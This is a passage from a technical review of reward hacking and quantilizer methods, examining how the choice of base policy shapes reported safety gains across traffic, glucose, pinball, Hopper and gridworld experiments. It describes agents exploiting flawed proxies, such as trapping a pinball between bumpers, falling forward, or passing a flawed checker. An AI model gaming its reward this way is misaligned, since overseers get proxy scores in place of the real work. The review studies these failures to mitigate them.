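As in the four-base example, most of the apparent safety benefit comes from the base. In the traffic environment, the best regularised agent beats the unpenalised agent by 56.23, and the base alone beats the unpenalised agent by 55.10. The base accounts for 98% of the difference in traffic, 95% in glucose, 90% in the pandemic and 51% in the tomato garden. A weaker base would leave more room for improvement, so the same agent would look better at optimising. The penalty would also keep the agent close to a worse policy, so the agent itself would probably change.

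The best results also relied on the true reward, because the researchers used it to pick the penalty strength. They tested a rule that instead picks the strength at which the agent's divergence from the base drops most sharply, which doesn't require the true reward. The rule worked well in traffic, where the agent with the full occupancy penalty scored −1.25. In glucose, the two versions of the occupancy penalty scored −158.7 and −181.7, about twice as far below zero as the base, although the paper describes the rule's results as close to the best ones.

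Some results lie so close to the base's true reward that labelling them over-optimised means little. One traffic setting had a median true reward of −2.46, just below the base's −2.28, with a standard deviation of 0.65 between runs. By comparison, an agent that parks on the slip road scores −57. If the base were a slightly slower driver, this setting would no longer count as over-optimised.

Laidlaw and colleagues varied the type of penalty, its strength and several details of training, but they used only one base in each environment. We therefore can't tell from their results how much a different base would have changed the true rewards or the verdicts.

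### Training against the worst acceptable reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the same definition but train agents differently. Their agent maximises its reward under the worst true reward that could have correlation r with the proxy on the base's behaviour. They find this worst case exactly, which gives a sharper lower limit than the earlier theorem. If g is the gain in proxy reward in standard deviations, then

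(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

For a quantilizer with a normally distributed proxy, q = 0.1 and r = 0.9, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.50 to 0.52 standard deviations. Both limits reach zero at the same r, so a guaranteed gain still requires r above 0.81.

The experiments used the same five kinds of environment. The new agents did better than those of Laidlaw and colleagues under worst-case rewards and remained competitive on the actual true reward. For the traffic and pandemic environments, Liu and colleagues then drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlation levels. The main version of their agent had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels, while the base policy had the lowest average at every level.

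This experiment changed r by changing the true reward and kept the same trained policies. Changing the base would be a different test because it would also change the true reward to beat and the set of worst cases, so worst-case scores from two bases are not directly comparable.

The value of r that the agent assumes is also a design choice. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. These values are training settings and don't measure how well the proxies match the true rewards. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which worst case is meaningful when r is unknown.

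Behaviour outside the base's support is a further difficulty, because the correlation places no limit on the true reward there and the worst case is arbitrarily bad. Some trained policies did leave the support, and Liu and colleagues excluded those trajectories from the scores and reported their frequency separately. This exclusion could inflate the score of a policy that strays from the base. More thorough training of the network that estimates divergence from the base made straying much rarer. An exact quantilizer never leaves the support, so its worst-case score would need no exclusions.

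### Definitions without a base

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) use no base policy. They call a proxy and a true reward gameable over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. This definition does not depend on how the second policy compares with a human, a random policy or anything else outside the set.

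By this standard, nearly every proxy is gameable. Suppose a proxy's only flaw is that it passes both good results, worth 8, and ordinary results, worth 5. A policy that always produces ordinary results has a true reward of 5 and passes every time. A policy that produces good results on 90% of attempts and failures, worth 0, on the rest has a true reward of 7.2, but the proxy ranks it lower because it passes less often.

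Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. A policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation. If a set of policies includes every small variation on some policy, two such functions will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank all the policies identically or one function is constant. This holds even if the set is restricted to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. But for a finite set containing policies that behave differently, there is always a proxy that never reverses the true reward's ranking of any two policies, yet is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

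The paper describes the strictness of its definition as the main limitation, since a gameable proxy may never lead to gaming in practice. It suggests that future work weight each case by the probability that optimisation will reach the policies involved. These weights would depend on where optimisation starts, which in many experiments is the base distribution.

The choice of base also matters when the policies in the set are quantilizers that share one base and differ in q. For the language model in the four-base example, lowering q from 0.7 to 0.2 raises the proxy reward from 6.0 to 8.5 but lowers the true reward from 4.6 to 3.5, so the two rewards are gameable over that set. Quantilizers built on the human demonstrations never exploit, and their proxy and true rewards are equal at every q, so the same two rewards are ungameable among them.

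## What happens when the base is human demonstrations?

A person demonstrating a task can show an agent things that the proxy reward leaves out. Carey built a theory of quantilizers on this idea and tested it on three simulated tasks, using recorded human play as the base distribution.

The theory concerns hidden reward, which is true reward minus proxy reward. This is the hidden cost from the 1/q bound with its sign reversed. In what Carey calls a robust reward problem, the agent knows the available actions, their proxy rewards and the distribution of human demonstrations, but only a set of possibilities for the hidden reward. Carey compares strategies by their guarantees, meaning their expected true reward under the worst possibility in the set.

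If every hidden reward were possible, no strategy could guarantee anything. Carey therefore assumes that the demonstrations are k-adequate, meaning their average hidden reward is at least −k. Carey reasons that a good teacher may leave a requirement out of the proxy reward as long as the demonstrations respect it. If the teacher often breaks an unstated rule, k is large.

### What each agent can guarantee

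Suppose an agent learns from couriers, its proxy reward is parcels delivered per hour, and k is 0.5. The numbers are invented.

| Way of working | Share of demonstrations | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10% | 10 |
| Steady | 40% | 6 |
| Slow | 50% | 4 |

The demonstrations average 5.4 parcels an hour, so an imitator can guarantee 5.4 − 0.5 = 4.9, whatever the limits on hidden reward. A 0.5-quantilizer works fast 20% of the time and steadily the other 80%, averaging 6.8 parcels an hour, but its guarantee depends on how good or bad the hidden reward can be.

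If hidden reward is never positive, it can only reflect harm, such as damaged parcels. In the worst case, all the harm falls in the half of the demonstrations that the quantilizer keeps. Its average harm is then 0.5/0.5 = 1, and its guarantee is 5.8. For an agent that always works fast, all the harm could fall in a tenth of the demonstrations, which leaves a guarantee of 10 − 5 = 5. The quantilizer therefore has the best guarantee of the three.

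Carey extends this result, which is originally Taylor's, to hidden rewards with a positive upper limit b:

guarantee = expected proxy reward − k/q − (1/q − 1)b.

No strategy has a better guarantee than a quantilizer with the best choice of q, but the best q may be 1, which means imitating the couriers. If checking addresses could make a courier's work worth up to one parcel an hour more than the count shows, b is 1 and the 0.5-quantilizer's guarantee falls to 4.8, below the imitator's 4.9. A maximiser that invents a way of working no courier uses has no guarantee, because the demonstrations place no limit on its hidden harm.

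The result changes if hidden reward has a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose it can't fall below −3. The maximiser, which always works fast, then guarantees 10 − 3 = 7. The quantilizer's worst case is a hidden reward of −3 for fast and steady work and +2 for slow work, which keeps the couriers' average at −0.5. Because the quantilizer never does slow work, it guarantees only 6.8 − 3 = 3.8. If the limit is −8 instead, the maximiser guarantees 2, the quantilizer −1.2 and the imitator still 4.9.

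Carey concludes that with only a lower limit, either maximising or imitating has the best guarantee. The theorem as written is stronger, because it rules out any strategy guaranteeing more than even the worse of the two. The example contradicts this, since the maximiser's 7 is more than the imitator's 4.9. Carey's proof shows only that no strategy beats the better of the two, which is enough for the conclusion.

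If hidden harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation has a guarantee. For example, a hidden reward of −1,000 for fast and steady work and +999 for slow work averages −0.5 for the couriers but −993.2 for the quantilizer. A similar reward works against any agent that departs from the base, however slightly. Such an agent does something more often than the couriers and something else less often, so a large enough harm from the first and benefit from the second can cancel out for the couriers but not for the agent.

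Carey also warns against agents that maximise a weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to humans, because they may settle on a single action. When actions vary continuously, as with the force on a joint, each exact action has zero probability in the demonstrations, so an agent that always chooses one can do unlimited hidden harm. A quantilizer avoids this by sampling from a range of actions.

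### Three games with a known exploit

Carey modified three standard simulated environments and added "RR", for robust reward, to their names. In Mountain Car-RR, a car has to get out of a valley and reach a finish line on the right-hand hill. Hopper-RR has a one-legged robot, and Video Pinball-RR is an Atari game. The pinball recordings came from *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* (2017), a collection of human game play.

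| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | Maximiser and its exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR | 901, by the experimenter | Car's rightward position at each step | −1 per step until the finish | SARSA: stays on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper-RR | 3,835, by Carey and a student volunteer | Average forward lean at the ankle | Time upright plus distance travelled | PPO: leans forward and falls over |
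| Video Pinball-RR | 380, from the public dataset | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for time spent between the upper-right bumpers | Rainbow: traps the ball between the bumpers, where it keeps scoring |

SARSA, PPO and Rainbow are reinforcement learning algorithms. Carey chose SARSA for Mountain Car because it performed well when trained on the true reward, whereas a deep Q-learning agent got stuck even with that reward. SARSA's failure when trained on the proxy is therefore more likely due to flaws in the proxy than to a weak learning algorithm.

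The theory treats each complete policy as one action and adds up rewards over a whole attempt. In the experiments, each quantilizer is a policy cloned from the recordings in the top fraction q, and the imitator is cloned from all of them. The quantilizers do not replay recordings, because the key presses from an old attempt might not work in a new one. In Mountain Car, for example, the starting position varies.

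Carey's methods section gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the caption of the results figure lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The discussion of the results refers to q = 0.01, so the caption is probably right. The Hopper data has a smaller discrepancy, since Carey's 1,462 attempts and the volunteer's 2,273 add up to 3,735 rather than the stated 3,835.

### Quantilizers against maximisers and imitators

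The quantilizers achieved higher true reward than the maximiser in all three tasks. They clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper at q = 0.01. Carey averaged the results over five training runs and reported them in a plot and text, without a table of scores.

| Task | Proxy reward as q falls | True reward compared with the imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR | Rises | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper-RR | Rises | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
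| Video Pinball-RR | No clear trend | Somewhat worse |

According to the abstract, quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is too strong if imitation counts as a baseline. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the selection gain was negative, meaning that quantilization did worse than imitating the human demonstrations. Imitation therefore beat the maximiser by more than quantilization did.

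The two failures differ. In Mountain Car, stronger selection raised the proxy reward, but true reward was lower than under imitation, as expected with a flawed proxy. Cars start at a position of about −0.5 and finish at +0.5, so each step in the valley lowers the proxy total and each step high on the right-hand hill raises it. A small q could therefore favour recordings of players who dawdled near the finish, though Carey does not report whether the selected recordings included any.

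In Video Pinball, keeping higher-scoring games did not produce agents with clearly higher scores. Selection evidently had little effect on what the agents learned, so the experiment hardly tests whether a quantilizer over-optimises its proxy. Video Pinball was also the only task with a theoretical guarantee, because the penalty for using the bumpers can never be a bonus.

Hopper had no guarantee, but its proxy worked well on the base. In the human attempts, leaning forward went with better performance, although the maximiser leaned so far that it fell. Selecting the 1% of attempts with the most lean therefore also selected better hopping, which is why Carey expected the improvement.

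Carey notes that the guarantees might not hold in experiments, because a clone only approximates the selected recordings, which are only a sample of human behaviour. In Hopper, the network also averaged over possible movements instead of sampling one, so its actions could differ from anything the players did.

### Does a shortage of data explain the pattern?

Lowering q also leaves less data for training. These are the approximate numbers of recordings left at each value of q in the figure caption:

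| Task | All | q = 0.5 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR | 901 | 451 | 225 | 90 | 9 |
| Hopper-RR | 3,835 | 1,918 | 959 | 384 | 38 |
| Video Pinball-RR | 380 | 190 | 95 | 38 | 4 |

At q = 0.01, the one task with a clear success had 38 recordings, and the other two had 9 and 4. A network trained on so few recordings may memorise them instead of learning how to play. In Video Pinball, every clone trained for 10,000 steps with 512 examples per step, whatever the size of its dataset. If each video frame counts as one example, the imitator trained on each frame about twice, but a clone of the four best games would have trained on each frame about 100 times.

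But the number of recordings alone is a poor explanation. Video Pinball at q = 0.1 also had 38 recordings, and Mountain Car had 90, yet Carey reports no clear improvement over imitation in either task at any q. Performance on Hopper improved at the setting with the least data and hardly changed at the settings with more.

Recordings also differ in length. Hopper's 3,835 attempts took about four hours, or less than four seconds each, so 38 of average length total about two and a half minutes. The best pinball games last over three minutes each, so four of them total about 13 minutes. Pinball agents have to learn from images, which probably takes more data, but they had at least as much recorded play as the Hopper agents.

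Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020) test this more directly in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*. They cloned human play in twelve games, including Video Pinball, for which they also used 380 recordings from the Atari Grand Challenge. In the Atari games, they trained separately on all the recordings, the top half by game score and the top 5%. Carey built quantilizers with the same kind of filtered imitation, although Kanervisto and colleagues don't call their agents quantilizers.

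Their best pinball clone was trained on the top 5% of games, 19 in total. It scored 21,715, while an agent pressing random buttons scored 22,622. Training on 190 or 380 games did no better, so more data of this kind evidently would not have solved the problem, at least with their network. Carey's pinball clones may have failed for similar reasons.

Selection worked much better in the Atari game Q*bert. A clone of all the recordings was barely better than random play, but a clone of the top 5% closed more than 20% of the gap between random play and good human play. Clones trained on even fewer recordings scored much lower. In Space Invaders, a clone of the two best games scored 193, about the same as the 190 for a clone of all 905. The amount of data a quantilizer needs varies greatly between games, so the number of recordings left at a given q does not show whether it has enough.

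Carey's imitator had up to 100 times as many recordings as the quantilizer, which could hide a real benefit from selection. A fairer comparison would train a second imitator for each q on a random fraction q of the recordings. The second imitator and the quantilizer would then have the same number of recordings, so any difference between them would be due to the ranking.

### How competent are the demonstrators?

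Humans outscore random play by much more in some games than in others. In Q*bert, the top 5% of human games averaged 23,464 points, against 163 for random play. In Video Pinball, the top 5% averaged 34,880, only about one and a half times the random score, so a quantilizer had little skilled play to select. Carey's Hopper players probably fell over often, since their attempts were so short. Their poor play weakened the imitator and left more room for selection to help.

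*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of skill more systematically. Its datasets became robomimic, a widely used robotics benchmark. Six people remotely controlled a simulated robot arm, and each recorded 50 successful demonstrations. The researchers grouped the six people by experience into "better", "okay" and "worse" pairs.

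The next table gives success rates for clones of different groups. In the Can task, the robot moves a drink can between bins, and in the Square task it fits a square nut onto a rod. The basic clone uses only the current observation, while the clone with memory also uses earlier ones.

| Demonstrations used | Can, basic | Can, with memory | Square, basic | Square, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
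| All six people (300) | 86.0% | 100% | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| Better and okay (200) | 90.7% | 100% | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| Better only (100) | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Worse only (100) | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |

Training only on the better pair's demonstrations resembles using a quantilizer with q = 1/3 and a fairly reliable ranking. It beats training on everyone's demonstrations in only one of the four columns, by 6 points, and it lowers the success rate of the clone with memory by 12 points on Square. So selection can hurt even when the proxy is sound, because weaker demonstrations still contain useful information. Each figure is the best success rate reached during training, averaged over three runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

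Small datasets hurt cloning more on harder tasks. Mandlekar and colleagues also trained clones on subsets of the demonstrations chosen at random rather than by skill. With 20% of the data, the clones with memory still succeeded 75% to 100% of the time on Can and on the easier task of lifting a cube. On Square and on a task for two robot arms, performance dropped substantially even with 50% of the data. A benchmark builder could use a similar test to find the smallest q at which cloning still works.

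People act on memory and habit as well as on what they currently see, which may explain why the clones with memory did better. People also react late. Kanervisto and colleagues found that pairing each action with the image shown five frames (about 83 milliseconds) earlier improved the clones in three Atari games. Ranking attempts by score cannot correct this delay, because it is present in every recording.

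Results from computer-generated demonstrations may not carry over to human ones. Mandlekar and colleagues compared a basic clone with BCQ, a reinforcement learning method that learns from recordings alone, on the Can task. BCQ succeeded more often than the clone when the recordings came from partly trained agents (75.3% against 64.7%), but less often when they came from a skilled person (88.7% against 95.3%). *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) describes human demonstrations as harder to learn from because they mix several strategies and contain irregular noise. In its simulated moon-landing task, several established imitation methods appeared unable to learn from human attempts.

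### Which human attempts are worth copying?

A high-scoring demonstration can still be a poor one for a clone to copy. Kanervisto and colleagues recorded three people playing a survival scenario in the shooting game Doom, and all three got the maximum score in every game. But clones trained on a single player's games averaged between 4 and 11 points, depending on the player. A quantilizer that ranked these games by score would rank them all equally.

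In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in robots. A person can pick up a spoon by the edge of its head, but a robot copying that grip may drop it. The researchers trained a clone on all the demonstrations, recorded its successes and failures, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. They then removed demonstrations that looked like the failures. Policies trained on the remaining demonstrations succeeded 15 to 35 percentage points more often than clones trained on all of them.

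Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, also judge demonstrations by how a clone trained on them behaves. Their method estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the clone's actions in successful and failed attempts. They matched the best existing results on robomimic using less than a third of the data, selected this way. They also found that ranking demonstrations by intuitive measures of quality could give worse results than choosing them at random.

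These methods suggest that a designer could improve on Carey's procedure by ranking recordings according to how well a clone learns from them. The 1/q bound holds for the selected recordings however they are ranked, though not necessarily for a clone trained on them. The ranking would still be only as good as the measure of success. If a clone's exploit counted as a success, the ranking would favour the demonstrations that taught the exploit.

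Ranking demonstrations only by how the movement looks has mixed results. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks demonstrations by the frequencies in their motion, which reveal the inefficient control typical of inexperienced operators. Removing the lowest-ranked demonstrations consistently improved imitation in simulation and on real robots. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) instead estimates how much each demonstration influences the trained policy. Filtering out poor demonstrations, such as failures, also improved results.

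But *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) found that smoothness could be a misleading measure. Bedi used a scripted controller instead of people, deliberately spoiled 40% of the demonstrations and trained every clone on 150 demonstrations, so that the amount of data could not affect the comparison. When the spoiled demonstrations dropped the object partway, clones succeeded 36.0% of the time without filtering and 62.7% with perfect filtering. Ranking by smoothness tended to favour the spoiled demonstrations, and the success rate was 27.3%. Bedi treats the apparent drop below 36.0% as a trend, not a firm result, because there were only three training runs.

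When the faults were mostly shaky movements or attempts cut short, filtering by smoothness raised success from 55.3% to 70.0%, though results varied widely between runs. Smoothness may therefore be a suitable proxy for some faults and not others. For dropped objects, the best ranking compared each demonstration's path with similar ones and raised success to 48.0%, well short of perfect filtering.

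### Do the demonstrators know the exploit?

Human demonstrations may contain few exploits because people understand what the task is for, or because they have not discovered the exploits. Only the first explanation gives a designer reason to expect that demonstrations from new people will also contain few exploits.

Carey, the experimenter, made every Mountain Car recording and could have known about the proxy's flaw. Carey also made more than a third of the Hopper recordings. A demonstrator who knows about the flaw can make the quantilizer look safe by avoiding the exploit or dangerous by including it. Carey does not describe the players' instructions, so it is unclear whether such knowledge affected the results.

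The pinball players, by contrast, presumably played for a high score, which is the proxy reward. Carey added the bumper penalty after they had finished their games, so they had no reason to avoid the bumpers, and their play did not ensure that k would be small. If skilled players knew the trick, their games could also rank highest.

When q is small, very few exploits in the human demonstrations are enough to make the guarantee useless. At q = 0.01, if the ball spends at least 1% of an average human game between the bumpers, the bound allows the quantilizer to keep it there for the whole game. With only four games left, one game in which the player trapped the ball would make up a quarter of the recordings.

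Carey had a program that detected when the ball was between the bumpers. Running it on the 380 recordings would give k directly, and the share of bumper play in the games selected at each q. If a benchmark reported these figures, readers could tell whether a safe result came from careful selection or from players who never used the trick.

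## What happens when the base is a random policy?

A random policy avoids some problems with human recordings. No player's knowledge of the exploit can affect the result, and the experimenter can often calculate the base's exploit share exactly instead of estimating it from a few hundred games. But random behaviour seldom accomplishes much, so the quantilizer may have nothing good to select.

### A grid with one corrupt tile

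*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* contains a guarantee and an experiment for a quantilizer of this kind. The agent walks at random until it has visited every state. It then picks uniformly at random from the states whose proxy reward is at least δ, goes to that state and stays there. The base is therefore a uniform distribution over states, and the agent uses the random walk only to find them.

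If k of the m listed states are corrupt, the average true reward is at least δ(1 − k/m), as explained earlier. Everitt and colleagues remove m from this limit by assuming that high rewards are common. For any δ, at least a share 1 − δ of all N states must have a reward of δ or more. Then m is at least (1 − δ)N, and the limit becomes

δ × (1 − k/((1 − δ)N)).

This is highest at δ = 1 − √(k/N), where it equals (1 − √(k/N))². Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent's regret, meaning the true reward per step that it loses compared with the best policy, is at most

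1 − (1 − √(k/N))².

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises the proxy can have close to the maximum regret. The theorem also requires that the agent can reach any state from any other and can stay in any state.

The experiment uses a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. There are also one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9 on both measures. Empty tiles are worth 0.1, and walking into a wall gives no reward. The researchers ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The maximiser used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and moved at random 10% of the time.

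The next table gives the average true rewards. The last two columns are calculations from the set-up, not results from the paper. They show what the quantilizer should earn according to its definition, and what an agent would earn by picking one of the 25 tiles at random and staying there.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Quantilizer as defined | Random tile |
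|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 | 0.22 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Softmax Q-learning, which chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated value, earned only 0.03 to 0.11. Adding randomness to a maximiser is therefore not enough to protect it.

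No tile has a proxy reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds admit only the corrupt tile and the goals. With one goal, the quantilizer should choose the goal half the time and average 0.45. It should average 0.60 with two goals and 0.72 with four. The measured results for two and four goals are within about 0.1 of these values, which is roughly the variation expected by chance over 100 runs.

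The results for one goal do not fit. Chance could explain 0.378, but not 0.133 or 0.049, which would mean the agent ended on the goal in only about 15% and 5% of runs. The value 0.049 is also far below the guaranteed minimum for that threshold, 0.8 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.4. At δ = 0.2, the average proxy reward was 0.838, less than the reward for any admitted tile, so the agent must have spent considerable time on empty tiles. The program evidently did not follow the definition in these cases. The paper says that having more than one goal helps the quantilizer greatly, but it does not explain the shortfall.

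The regret bound does not apply to this grid either, because it assumes that at least half the tiles are worth 0.5 or more, and most of these are worth 0.1. If it did apply, it would guarantee a true reward of at least 0.64.

The experiment is still useful because the base is simple. Its exploit share, p, is 1/25, or 4%, and the thresholds correspond to q = 8%, 12% and 20% for one, two and four goals. Dividing p by q gives exploit shares of 50%, 33% and 20%, the same as choosing uniformly among the admitted tiles. A quantilizer with q fixed at 4% or less would always choose the corrupt tile.

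With a random base, the selection gain makes up 70% to 77% of the gain over Q-learning for the quantilizer as defined. Copying the base could not have produced this result, because a random tile is worth little. In the traffic, glucose and pandemic environments, by contrast, the base accounted for most of the difference.

### Random over what?

Choosing a state at random differs from choosing an action at random. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to an honest state and all the others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher proxy reward. If there are ten actions, a uniform choice between the two states gives the corrupt one 50% probability, but a uniform choice among the actions gives it 90%. A quantilizer with uniform actions as its base would end up in the corrupt state every time at any q up to 0.9.

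An experimenter could also choose at random among whole policies. Everitt and colleagues argue that sampling from the highest-scoring policies usually provides no good guarantee, because there may be many ways to reach and leave a single corrupt state, and every policy that passes through it scores highly. Suppose 95 of the 100 policies above the threshold collect their reward from the same corrupt tile, while the other five each use a different uncorrupted tile. Choosing a policy at random then leads to the corrupt tile 95% of the time, compared with one time in six when choosing at random among the six tiles.

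Their solution is to make the available policies depend on different states. The agent assigns each policy its own set of rewarding states, with no overlap, then picks a state at random from all the sets and follows that state's policy. A policy that collects reward from many states is therefore more likely to be chosen than one that relies on a single state.

This guarantee is weak when the agent has to travel between rewards. If a policy passes one rewarding tile every 20 steps, that tile contributes at most 1/20 of the maximum reward per step, so δ is at most 0.05. The paper describes the general agent as impractical because it has to estimate the value of every fixed policy.

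A random policy can mean several things, including a neural network with random weights. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, tested small networks of this kind without training them. They drew 10,000 networks of each design and ran each one 20 times on five simple control tasks. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, more than 3% of the simplest networks scored high enough to count as solving the task. In Mountain Car, no network reached the solved score of −110, and the best score was −120.2.

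These results depended on whether the networks had bias terms, which are constants added to each neuron's input. Without bias terms, the best 0.1% of Mountain Car networks scored −149 or better, but with them, a network at the threshold of the top 0.1% scored −200, which means it never reached the finish. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 would therefore have chosen among competent policies without bias terms and mostly failing ones with them, although both bases consist of random networks.

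### How competence shrinks with the length of the task

A random network depends on chance only when the experimenter draws its weights, because it then applies the same rule at every step, whereas a policy that picks a random action at each step depends on chance every time. The table shows the probability that this second kind of policy completes a task requiring an acceptable action at every step, for three shares of acceptable actions.

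| Steps | 1 in 4 actions acceptable | Half acceptable | 95% acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 77% |
| 10 | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 60% |
| 20 | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in a million | 36% |
| 50 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 8% |
| 100 | 1 in 10⁶⁰ | 1 in 10³⁰ | 0.6% |

The 1/q bound limits good behaviour as strictly as bad behaviour. If the base completes a 20-step task once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer that ranks whole attempts can complete it at most once in 10,000 attempts. If the exploit also takes 20 lucky steps, the same limit applies to it. The quantilizer looks extremely safe next to a maximiser that always exploits, but like the random policy in the four-base example, it achieves almost nothing.

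A smaller q would help only if honest success is easier to reach by chance than the exploit. Suppose half the actions are acceptable at each step, the exploit takes five steps and the honest solution takes 20. The random policy then exploits on 3.1% of attempts and succeeds honestly on about 0.0001%. If exploits score highest, the quantilizer exploits every time at any q of 3% or less. If the proxy is pass or fail, exploits outnumber honest passes by more than 30,000 to 1, so a quantilizer that samples passes in proportion to their base probability still exploits almost every time.

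The same base works well when the lengths are reversed. At q = 0.03, nearly everything in the quota is an honest success, and the exploit share is at most about 0.003%. The result depends on which behaviour is easier to reach by chance, because a random policy, unlike a person who understands the task, doesn't favour behaviour that the agent's designer would approve of.

Everitt and colleagues note that circling for boosts in the boat race scored only about 20% more than winning, and suggest that a quantilizer could give up that 20% and choose from a large range of winning policies. With a random base, however, having many winning policies is not enough. If random steering hits boosts far more often than it finishes a race, circling could still fill most of the quota.

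A graded proxy reduces the problem because the quantilizer can select partly correct attempts. Suppose a task has 50 steps with two actions each, and the proxy counts correct steps. Random attempts average 25. The best 1% average about 34, and the best one in a million average about 42. Selection improves on the base but still falls well short of a perfect 50.

### Random behaviour can contain enough information

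Random behaviour can still show which actions are good, although these odds suggest that it is nearly useless for long tasks. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, by Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), covers 155 deterministic tasks: 67 from Atari games, 55 from the Procgen collection of games and 33 from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. For every state and action, they calculated the average total reward from taking that action and then acting at random until the end. They then tested whether always taking the action with the highest average would be optimal.

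The simple rule was optimal in 104 of the 155 tasks, or 67%. PPO, the algorithm used to train Carey's Hopper maximiser, found an optimal policy for 95 of the tasks within five million steps. The simple rule was optimal in 80 of those 95, or 84%, and in 24 of the 60 that PPO did not solve.

The rule succeeds where random attempts fail because it selects again at every step. Laidlaw and colleagues do not discuss quantilizers, but with A available actions, their rule amounts to quantilizing each move separately with q = 1/A, ranking actions by their average reward under random play. Over 50 moves with three actions each, such an agent can make a sequence about 7 × 10²³ times as likely as it is under the base policy, so the 1/q bound rules out practically nothing.

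The finding shows that an agent built on random behaviour can be competent, but it provides no evidence that such an agent is safe. In the 104 tasks, the agent earns as much of the given reward as any maximiser could. If that reward were a flawed proxy and an exploit scored highest, the agent would use the exploit too. A larger q at each move would leave some randomness, but the study did not test this.

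Even when the information exists, it can be hard to find. Suppose only one sequence of T actions earns any reward. The rule is still optimal, because the correct first action has a slightly higher average reward than the others. But after that action, random play succeeds only once in A^(T−1) attempts, so an agent learning from samples would need an enormous number to notice the difference.

The effective horizon measures how much sampling an agent needs to find an optimal policy through random exploration. Laidlaw and colleagues imagine an agent that tries every sequence of the next k actions and estimates the value of each one from m random continuations. The effective horizon, H, is the smallest value of k + log_A(m) for which the agent finds an optimal policy at least half the time, where A is the number of available actions. The agent needs T² × A^H steps in total, where T is the length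 of an episode.

In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon H is at most 10.2. This gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁸ training steps, compared with about 10²⁵ in the worst case for a task of that length. PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million. H stays small even for long tasks when every correct action is rewarded, including when the agent receives all the rewards at the end. But H is about as large as the task length T when only one complete sequence of actions earns a reward.

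The tasks lasted only 10 to 200 steps, and the researchers cut some short to keep the calculations manageable. Chance events in the environment also make the result somewhat weaker. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) changed the same 155 tasks so that each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of them, the rule still got at least 95% of the way from the lowest return to the best possible one, a looser standard than the exact optimality in the earlier study.

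In *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove that the rule is always optimal in tasks where there are no chance events, no two action sequences lead to the same state, and the only reward is a pass or fail at the end. Writing out an answer to a mathematics problem is one such task. The average reward after an action is then the chance that a random continuation passes. This is zero only if no continuation can pass, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest average never makes passing impossible if it was possible at the start.

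The theorem counts every pass as a success, including passes that come from exploiting a flawed checker. Suppose that 1% of random continuations from one opening pass by using an exploit, while 0.01% from another pass with honest answers. The rule always chooses the first opening. Like selection from complete random attempts, it favours whichever kind of pass is easier to reach by chance.

The theorem also doesn't account for the number of samples needed. Language models write in word fragments called tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random policy would produce a particular ten-token answer once in 10⁵⁰ attempts on average. The practical method of He and colleagues therefore draws its answers from a pretrained model. The method's gains on mathematics competitions are evidence about what such a model can provide, not about random text.

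### Which tasks suit a random base?

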